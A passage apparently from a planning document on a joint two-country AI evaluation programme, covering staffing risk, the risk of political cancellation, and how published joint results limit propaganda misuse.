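| The testing body changes or loses its staff | The people who wrote the tasks move to other work | Have the parent organisation sign the agreement and name deputies |

Political cancellation is probably the most likely of these, and the one the engineers are least able to prevent. They can limit the damage by keeping the stages short. If the practice round takes six weeks and ends with its own brief report, a cancellation in the third month would still leave both countries with 100 tasks, working software and a record of where their testers disagreed.

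Propaganda is harder to contain because it needs no false figures. A politician could truthfully say that the other country's model leaked data in 60 more tasks than his own country's, and leave out that both models failed hundreds of tasks. The joint report can't prevent this, but if it is already public, a journalist can check the claim the same day.
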